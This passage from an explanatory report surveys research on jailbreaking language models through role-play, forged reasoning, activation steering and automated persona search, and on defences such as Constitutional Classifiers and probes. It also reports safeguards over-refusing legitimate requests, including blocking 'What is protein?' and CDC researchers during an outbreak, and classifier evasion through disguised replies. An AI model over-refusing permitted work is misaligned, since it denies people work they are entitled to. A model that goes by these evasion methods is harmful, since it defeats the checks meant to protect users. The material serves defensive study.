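| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 57% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91% | 83% |
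| gpt-oss-20B | 94% | 76% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 2% | 59% |
| Qwen3 32B | 57% | 82% |
| Phi-4 3.8B | 1% | 67% |
| Phi-4 14B | 55% | 0% |

OpenAI's two gpt-oss models differed most. The smaller one complied with most requests under either method. The larger one mostly refused under weaker steering and produced gibberish under stronger steering. Agarwal and colleagues found no setting in between that made it comply.

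The two methods give conflicting results for some of the other models. Under Universal Steering, the larger Phi-4 model looks much more vulnerable than the smaller one, but under Representation Engineering it looks much safer. A low rate can mean that the method found a poor direction, so the audit alone cannot show that a model is robust.

### From an internal push to a typed sentence

Agarwal and colleagues did not test whether users could get the same compliance with a prompt. Other studies show that steering can overstate or understate what a prompt can do. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) got past gpt-oss-120B's refusals more than 80% of the time using text alone, although steering had failed completely on that model.

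Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, found the opposite in a version of Llama 3 8B trained to withstand disturbances to its activations. A simple text attack that dictates the first word of the reply worked on 93% of harmful requests to the ordinary Llama 3 8B but on none to the hardened version. Steering still worked on the hardened version 91% of the time. These figures come from searching the replies for particular phrases, which is less reliable than having a judge assess the content.

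Mishra and colleagues also proved that, under realistic assumptions, almost surely no prompt produces exactly the same activations as steering. A model can receive only a limited number of prompts, and each produces its own activations. In the toy model from the start of this account, steering moved an activation from (5, 1) to (6.2, 2.6). The possible prompts produce scattered points in that space, and there is no reason for one of them to fall exactly on (6.2, 2.6). Even if someone designed the steering to match a prompt's activations at one token, the activations would almost surely differ at the next.

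They checked this on three small models with a method that works out a prompt from the activations it produces. The method recovered every prompt from ordinary activations but failed at the first token on steered ones. When they forced it to choose the nearest tokens, it usually returned the original request, which the model still refused.

The proof concerns exact matches, and Mishra and colleagues leave open whether a prompt could produce activations close to the steered ones. A user also doesn't need to reproduce a steered activation, because any prompt that gets the same answer will do. In one of their experiments, a long series of example harmful questions and answers made Llama comply, while its activations moved further from the steered ones. Prompting and steering can therefore produce similar replies through different activations, so knowing how to steer a model does not give a researcher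 a prompt that works.

Attacks on a model's activations are also harder to transfer between models. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) reports that such attacks jailbroke the model they were made in but failed on others. Unlike a prompt, which users can type into any chatbot, a direction is specific to the model in which researchers measured it.

### Role confusion and who is speaking

Ye and colleagues provide some of the strongest evidence that internal measurements can predict an attack's success. They use "role" to mean the source of a piece of text, such as the developer, the user, a web page or the model's own reasoning, rather than a character the model plays. Chat software labels each source with markers, and developers train models to give some sources more authority than others.

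To measure which source a model perceives, Ye and colleagues placed the same passages of ordinary web text inside the markers for each of five roles. They then trained probes to identify the role from the model's activations. Because the passages were identical across roles, the probes had to rely on the effect of the markers.

They then applied the probes to a conversation about gardening. On average, the probes gave passages of the model's reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning. The average was 83% after they removed the markers, and 85% when they marked the whole conversation as the user's text. The model's internal representation of a passage's source depended much more on how the text sounded than on its label.

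Ye and colleagues tested the consequences with prompts that imitated a model reasoning its way to the conclusion that a harmful request was allowed. Six OpenAI models had answered at most 4% of the harmful requests when asked directly or with standard jailbreaks. With the imitated reasoning, they answered 60% on average, and the three GPT-5 models answered between 17% and 52%. Absurd arguments, such as one based on the colour of the user's shirt, worked almost as often as plausible ones. When another model reworded the arguments to remove the imitation, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

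The probes could estimate the chance of success before the model generated any text. Ye and colleagues divided 626 attempts into groups by how strongly the model represented the forged text as its own reasoning. Attacks succeeded 9% of the time in the lowest group and 90% in the highest. Half the attempts used the reworded text, so part of this difference comes from comparing two very different styles.

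A second test avoided that problem. It used prompt injections hidden in web pages that an AI agent had to summarise. Ye and colleagues kept the instruction the same and varied the text around it in 212 ways. Over 1,000 attempts, the attack's success rate rose from 2% when the model represented the instruction least strongly as coming from the user to 70% when it did so most strongly.

Gupta and Tembey, who work at a security company, tested an adapted version of the role probes on two newer open models in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026). This version ranked successful injections above harmless inputs 82% of the time on Qwen3.6 and 80% on Gemma 4, compared with 63% and 76% for failed injections. The measure therefore tracks success to some extent, but a method based on the model's attention did better, at 95% and 89% for successful injections. Two other detectors separated failed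 injections from harmless inputs better than they separated successful ones, so a detector can recognise an attack without measuring whether it will work.

### How far role confusion applies to the grandmother

These results do not apply directly to fictional characters. The grandmother prompt came from a user and read like user text, and Clyde answered in its own turn. A probe that identifies the source of text could have labelled every part correctly without detecting the jailbreak.

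Some versions of DAN may be a closer match, because prompts that claim to switch on a developer mode invoke the authority of another source. Ye and colleagues limit their account to attacks that impersonate a more trusted role and leave open whether it fits other kinds of attack. Nobody has yet shown that their measure predicts which fictional characters will work as jailbreaks.

The broader and more relevant finding is that the models relied on style and on claims in the text to tell who was speaking, rather than on the markers developers intended for this. That resembles the view of Shanahan and colleagues, and of Marks and colleagues, that the words in a conversation affect which character a model plays. The probes measure part of this process, but not whether the speaker is a grandmother, a detective or an unrestricted AI.

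The work also comes closer to predicting new jailbreaks than most probe studies do, because a hypothesis about how models perceive roles led to a new kind of attack. But the attack required no access to weights, and the probes scored prompts that already existed. The new idea came from people reasoning about how models work, as did Wei and colleagues' two principles.

### Predicting which jailbreaks will transfer

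Once someone has found a jailbreak, activations can help predict whether it will work on another model. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, applied 33 known types of jailbreak to 313 harmful requests and tested the resulting 10,329 prompts on 20 open-weight models. They collected ten replies per prompt from each model.

They measured the similarity of two models using 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they found the 100 other prompts with the nearest activations in each model, then calculated how much the two sets overlapped. For example, if they had used only the three nearest, and one model placed a question about bread closest to questions about cake, flour and ovens while the other placed it closest to questions about cake, flour and toast, the models would share two of the four distinct neighbours, an overlap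 of 0.5.

When two models were highly similar, jailbreaks that were strong on one consistently tended to work on the other. Less similar pairs varied, and some still shared many weaknesses. The relationship between similarity and shared weaknesses was stronger among models with at least 14 billion weights.

Angell and colleagues then tested whether making two models more similar makes jailbreaks more likely to transfer between them. They trained three models to imitate other models' replies to harmless prompts, which raised the similarity between one imitator and the model it imitated from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three pairs, strong jailbreaks for the imitator became more likely to work on the model it imitated.

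A later version of the paper, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, found that persona jailbreaks transferred far more often than those that hide a request in a cipher. This may help explain why DAN's makers could reuse their ideas on new chatbots. A developer could use the method to predict which jailbreaks of an older model will work on the next one, but the method starts from known jailbreaks and does not suggest new ones.

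### Forecasting success without looking inside

Panfilov and colleagues made a quantitative forecast without any internal measurements. They had language models attack other language models in more than 600 pairings, using four programs that imitate human jailbreakers. They compared the success rates with scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

Stronger attackers succeeded more often, and stronger targets were generally harder to jailbreak. For a given target, the relationship followed an S-shaped curve:

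logit(success rate) = k × [logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)] + b

The logit of a proportion p is ln(p / (1 − p)), which turns the S-shaped curve into a straight line. For the typical target, k was 1.73 and b was −0.79. Panfilov and colleagues assumed that a human attacker would score 0.898, which leads to these forecasts:

- Against a target that scores 0.80, the difference in logits is 0.79, and the predicted success rate is about 64%.
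- Against a target that scores 0.95, the difference is −0.77, and the predicted rate is about 11%.

Panfilov and colleagues fitted the curve to Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, and it closely matched the results on commercial reasoning models from Google and OpenAI that were not used in the fit. It failed on four early Llama models, which resisted attacks much better than the curve predicted from their scores, probably because of their safety training.

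The forecast covers the success rate of attacks like the four in the study. It does not identify a character, a scene or any other part of a prompt, and a new kind of attack could shift the curve. The forecast for human attackers also represents them as one attacker of fixed ability, but the users who developed DAN learned from one another.

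## How developers look for and block role-play prompts

Developers cannot yet examine a model's weights and list the characters and scenes that will get past its refusals. They therefore look for working prompts by trying them, much as Reddit users did, although language models can now do most of the trying. Developers then train the model on the prompts that worked, or add a separate program that checks the conversation regardless of which character the model is playing.

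### Automated search

In 2023, Shah and colleagues had a language model write persona prompts for jailbreaking other models. Programs like this save labour but can produce repetitive prompts. Morasso, Hameed and colleagues (2026) found in *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* that TAP, an established search program, relied heavily on role-play and less on other approaches.

TAP needs only black-box access. One language model writes prompts, the target model answers them, and a third model scores each answer from 0 to 10. The program keeps the ten best prompts, uses the first model to write three variations of each, and repeats the process until an answer scores 10 or ten rounds have passed.

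Morasso and colleagues used invented users to make the search for jailbreak prompts more varied. A language model makes up six users, such as a student, a doctor or a criminal, and rewrites the harmful request as something each of them might want. The method then gives each user two strategies from a list of twelve that includes role-play and persuasion, and runs a separate search for each user.

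They tested this on 50 harmful requests to gpt-oss-120B, which Agarwal and colleagues could not make comply by steering. When Llama 3.3 70B wrote the prompts, TAP succeeded on 57.7% of the requests and the new version on 97.3%. When a much smaller model wrote them, the rates were 41% and 98%. The strategies alone added 34.7 percentage points with Llama, most of the improvement. The invented users mainly increased the number of different prompts that worked for each request.

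The comparison somewhat favours the new version because its six searches make more attempts than one. With Llama, the new version sent about 90 prompts per request, against TAP's 56. gpt-oss-120B also scored its own replies. Its scores agreed with one person's at 0.65, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so some of the successes may be doubtful.

### Paying outsiders to look

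After its 2022 work with crowdworkers, Anthropic offered red-teamers up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that could get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An early version of a safeguard called Constitutional Classifiers protected the model.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, estimate that 183 active participants spent about 4,700 hours trying to jailbreak a model guarded by classifiers. The participants tried role-play, DAN, ciphers and conversations that became harmful gradually. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

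The most successful participants mainly reworded the questions until they looked harmless, or got very long answers that happened to earn points from the automatic grader. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the grading was easier to beat than the safeguard. But this prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, too much for a commercial product.

### Training on jailbreaks that worked

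Once developers have a collection of jailbreaks, they can train a model to refuse them. The WildTeaming project did this in 2024, combining tactics from real users' conversations into new training examples.

Morasso and colleagues trained three small open-weight models on 300 prompts from their own search. They paired each prompt with a refusal that named the prompt's strategy, so that the models might learn the strategy as well as the wording. Before training, the models refused 26% to 36% of 400 harmful prompts from a public collection, and afterwards they refused at least 96%. The reported precision implies that the trained models also refused about 3% to 6% of 400 harmless prompts. Those were ordinary instructions, so the rate could be higher for harmless role-play.

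Morasso and colleagues ran their search again on the trained models. When IBM's Granite model both wrote the prompts and answered them, the attack success rate fell from 100% to 33.7%, and the search needed about five times as many prompts. Qwen also improved greatly. Llama 3.1 8B became only slightly harder to jailbreak, although the search needed two to four times as many prompts. A high score on a fixed set of prompts therefore did not guarantee much protection against a program that could keep rewording its prompts.

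Developers can also respond to a new jailbreak without changing the model's weights. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval*, placed examples of harmful requests and refusals ahead of the user's message for the model to imitate. They tested this on three small open-weight models with a jailbreak called Skeleton Key:

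| Examples ahead of the message | Average attack success rate |
|---|---:|
| None | 53.4% |
| Ordinary harmful requests | 40.6% |
| Requests using a different jailbreak | 42.5% |

Fixed examples gave little protection against a jailbreak they did not include, and on Qwen the ordinary ones slightly reduced protection. But four examples of the attack in use brought its average success rate below 10%. Chen and colleagues therefore built a program that stores examples of many attacks and retrieves the closest matches to each new prompt. For two of the three attacks they tried, it found the right examples nearly every time once the store held 8 to 16 examples of the attack, even among thousands of others.

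Someone still has to notice a new jailbreak before developers can add examples of it to the store. Chen and colleagues' test prompts also used the same attacks as the stored examples, so it is unclear how much a user could change a jailbreak before the program stopped recognising it.

### From a report to a fix

The fix for the jailbreak that led the US government to restrict Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 is well documented. The jailbreak involved computer security and had no fictional character, but a developer could handle a reported role-play prompt in the same way.

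Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) identifies the testers as Amazon researchers. Anthropic reviewed their report with Amazon and the government, and found that several weaker models could identify the same software flaws. It still trained a new classifier to block the reported technique, which it did in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding. Anthropic restored access on 1 July, 19 days after suspending it.

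The 99% figure applies to the technique in the report and may be different for variations of it. For example, a model trained on many versions of the grandmother prompt might learn to refuse when a late grandmother, a bedtime story and a weapon appear together. A user might then get past it by changing the relative and the occasion, since the prompt doesn't depend on those details to work. The developer could add the new version to the training data, but teaching the model a broader rule, such as refusing whenever a relative discusses chemistry, would also block harmless stories.

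Developers also have to decide which reports to deal with first. Anthropic has drafted a 0-to-4 severity scale for computer-security jailbreaks. The score depends on how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do, how many tasks it works for, and how easy it is to find and use. A jailbreak that adds nothing scores 0, however famous it is. By this reasoning, the grandmother prompt would have been a minor problem if Clyde's list of ingredients was already easy to find elsewhere.

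### Checking the reply as well as the prompt

Constitutional Classifiers start from a list of rules, written in ordinary language, about what a chatbot may and may not discuss. One rule might permit high-school chemistry and another forbid help with buying restricted chemicals. A language model without harmlessness training writes example conversations for each rule. Other programs translate and reword these conversations or put them inside known jailbreaks. Two classifiers are trained on the results. One checks the user's prompt, and the other checks the chatbot's reply as it appears and can stop it partway through.

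A fictional frame should affect the second classifier less than it affects the chatbot. The classifier does not have to play the grandmother, so it has no instruction to stay in character that competes with safety. It also reads the chatbot's answer, which the user controls less than the prompt. A user can put almost any story around a request for napalm, but a useful answer has to include ingredients and steps. The developer therefore needs to have listed the subject as forbidden, but does not need to have foreseen the grandmother story.

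Disguised requests get through more easily when a filter checks only the prompt. Morasso and colleagues ran their search prompts through the safety classifier Llama Guard 3. Llama wrote 437 prompts that got past gpt-oss-120B's refusals, and Llama Guard 3 missed 418 of them.

Sharma and colleagues measured what each layer of defence contributed, using a sample of prompts from their red-teaming programme. Claude's own safety training reduced the attack success rate from about 16% to 14%. Adding the prompt classifier reduced it to 2%, and adding the reply classifier reduced it to 0.5%. The starting rate was low partly because many participants had changed the questions so much that the answers were no longer harmful.

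Sharma and colleagues also trained a version of the classifiers that uses less compute to block chemical-weapons information, and tested it on computer-generated jailbreaks, including held-out attacks. Claude blocked 14% of the attempts alone and 95% with the classifiers. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. The researchers chose the classifiers' cut-offs using their jailbreak dataset, so the 95% may be slightly too high.

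### Replies in disguise

A user can get round a check on replies by having the chatbot disguise them. In further tests, people got Claude to replace the names of chemicals with innocent words, so that its reply looked harmless to a classifier that had not seen the prompt. Others hid parts of a request in a long piece of computer code.

Such disguises can make a model's answers worse. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, measured how two of them affected Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test. The score fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and to 32.3% with the other. This difference worried the researchers because it suggested that attackers could find a disguise that lowered accuracy less.

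They responded by having one classifier read the reply together with the prompt. The story is then visible to the classifier again, but its task is still to judge the conversation, not to continue it. To reduce the cost, they later put a smaller classifier in front, which passed only suspicious conversations to the larger one. The final version replaced the smaller classifier with a probe on the chatbot's own activations. These are the results for the four systems:

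| System | Computing cost | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Prompt and reply checked separately | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Reply read with its prompt | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The cost column is relative to the first system, which is set at 100. A serious weakness is a jailbreak that got the system to answer more than five of eight questions about weapons in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. There were only 13 in the first system and one in the last, so the exact rates are uncertain.

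The probe takes little extra computation because it uses activations the chatbot already computes. The probe scores the reply as the chatbot writes it and averages the scores over recent tokens, so one alarming word should not stop a story. It sent about 5.5% of real traffic to the classifier. The final score was 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Combining the scores helped because the probe and classifier tended to make different mistakes.

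White-box access is therefore useful against jailbreaks, even though it does not let developers predict them. This probe also has an easier task than the ones Kirch and colleagues tested on held-out attacks, because it processes the harmful answer as it appears instead of predicting from the prompt whether an attack will work. Cunningham and colleagues compared probes on about 7,000 conversations from red-teamers whose work had not been in the training data, though these red-teamers may have used familiar methods.

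Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak, one that would get the system to answer all eight questions at the required level of detail. Paid testers also found none in the previous version, but experts outside the paid programme found some, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

These classifiers cover only weapons. To cover other subjects, a developer needs more rules and training data, and otherwise must rely on the chatbot's own refusals. Developers can strengthen those refusals with methods such as HARC, which links the signals of harm and refusal, or activation capping, which keeps a model near its Assistant persona.

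### False alarms on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 with classifiers that also cover computer security and biology. It set them to block some requests that were probably harmless, and called this a "safety margin". With this margin, a jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifiers may reach only harmless material. When a classifier blocks a request, a less capable Claude model answers instead.

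At launch, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the safeguards were triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure is not directly comparable with the 0.05% of traffic in Cunningham and colleagues' trial, because a session can include many requests and Fable 5's classifiers covered more subjects. The classifiers were broad enough to catch very basic questions. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that the question "What is protein?" was passed to the weaker model. Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that Anthropic reduced the biology blocks by about 85% in August.

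Europa Press' *Vulneran la seguridad de Claude Fable 5 en menos de 48 horas* (2026) reported that a researcher got past Claude Fable 5's filters within two days of testing. The jailbreak may have been narrow, so the report does not contradict Anthropic's statement that nobody had found a universal one. Anthropic also thinks it is probably impossible to make any model immune to jailbreaks.

### How recent models fare

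Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 commercial models without their product filters in *Proprietary Problems*, a study from Cisco, which sells AI security products. They used single prompts and conversations in which the attacker could respond to a refusal. Role-play was the most successful of the five conversational strategies they compared, working in 29.9% of attempts. Gradual escalation was the least successful, at 20.0%.

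The choice of model mattered much more. Within each strategy, the success rates for the most and least vulnerable models differed by at least 79 percentage points. These are the results for six of the models, with all strategies combined:

| Model | Single prompt | Conversation |
|---|---:|---:|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 24.0% | 43.5% |
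| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused almost every prompt sent on its own but were more vulnerable in conversation, while Nova 2 Lite showed the opposite pattern. Letting Grok reason before it answered halved its vulnerability in conversation. In Chowdhury and colleagues' experiment, reasoning made little difference to how often Qwen3 complied with role-play requests, so the benefit may depend on the model.

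Conley and Chang chose many of the prompts because they were difficult to refuse, so the percentages do not estimate how often ordinary users succeed. They also calculated the percentages per attempt, and conversations averaged nearly five attempts, so an attacker who persists through a whole conversation may succeed more often than the table suggests. They did not test Fable 5, which was released two weeks after they published their results.

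*No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, July 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Cisco's researchers had obtained information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns by gradually steering the conversation. Claude had meanwhile blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak, so safeguards on the same subject could both miss harmful requests and block legitimate ones.

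### The cost to fiction

Blocking role-play jailbreaks can also make chatbots worse at legitimate fiction, as when Claude v1.3 refused a harmless question inside a role-play prompt.

*Moral RolePlay*, the benchmark introduced in *Too Good to be Bad*, measures a less obvious cost, in which a model accepts a role and plays it badly. It gives models 800 characters from existing stories, with 200 at each of four moral levels, and tells them to perform as expert actors. Language models then look for places where the performance does not fit the character and rate how serious each one is. The score is:

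S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1Dₘ + 0.15T

Here D is the total of the ratings, Dₘ is the highest single rating, and T is the number of turns the character speaks. A villain who speaks four times, with one lapse rated 3 and another rated 1, would score 5 − 2 − 0.3 + 0.6 = 3.3.

The models' average scores were 3.21 for moral paragons, 3.14 for good characters with flaws, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. Most of the drop came between the flawed characters and the egoists, who were selfish but not malicious. Models often replaced subtle malice with open aggression, so a scheming courtier might shout at people. The pattern was the same whether the prompt told the model it was the character or was playing the character.

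The researchers suspect that safety training causes this, because it discourages the deceit and manipulation that such characters need, but they did not compare the same models before and after safety training. Villains made up only 2.6% of the characters in the larger collection from which the test was drawn. If villains are as rare in training text, models may instead have had fewer examples to learn from.

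Classifiers that check replies could reduce this conflict. A developer who relies on them for the most dangerous subjects could let the chatbot play a convincing poisoner, as long as the reply does not include a working recipe. But crime writers may still get more false alarms than most users. The 0.05% refusal rate in Cunningham and colleagues' trial would not show this, because it is an average over all traffic.
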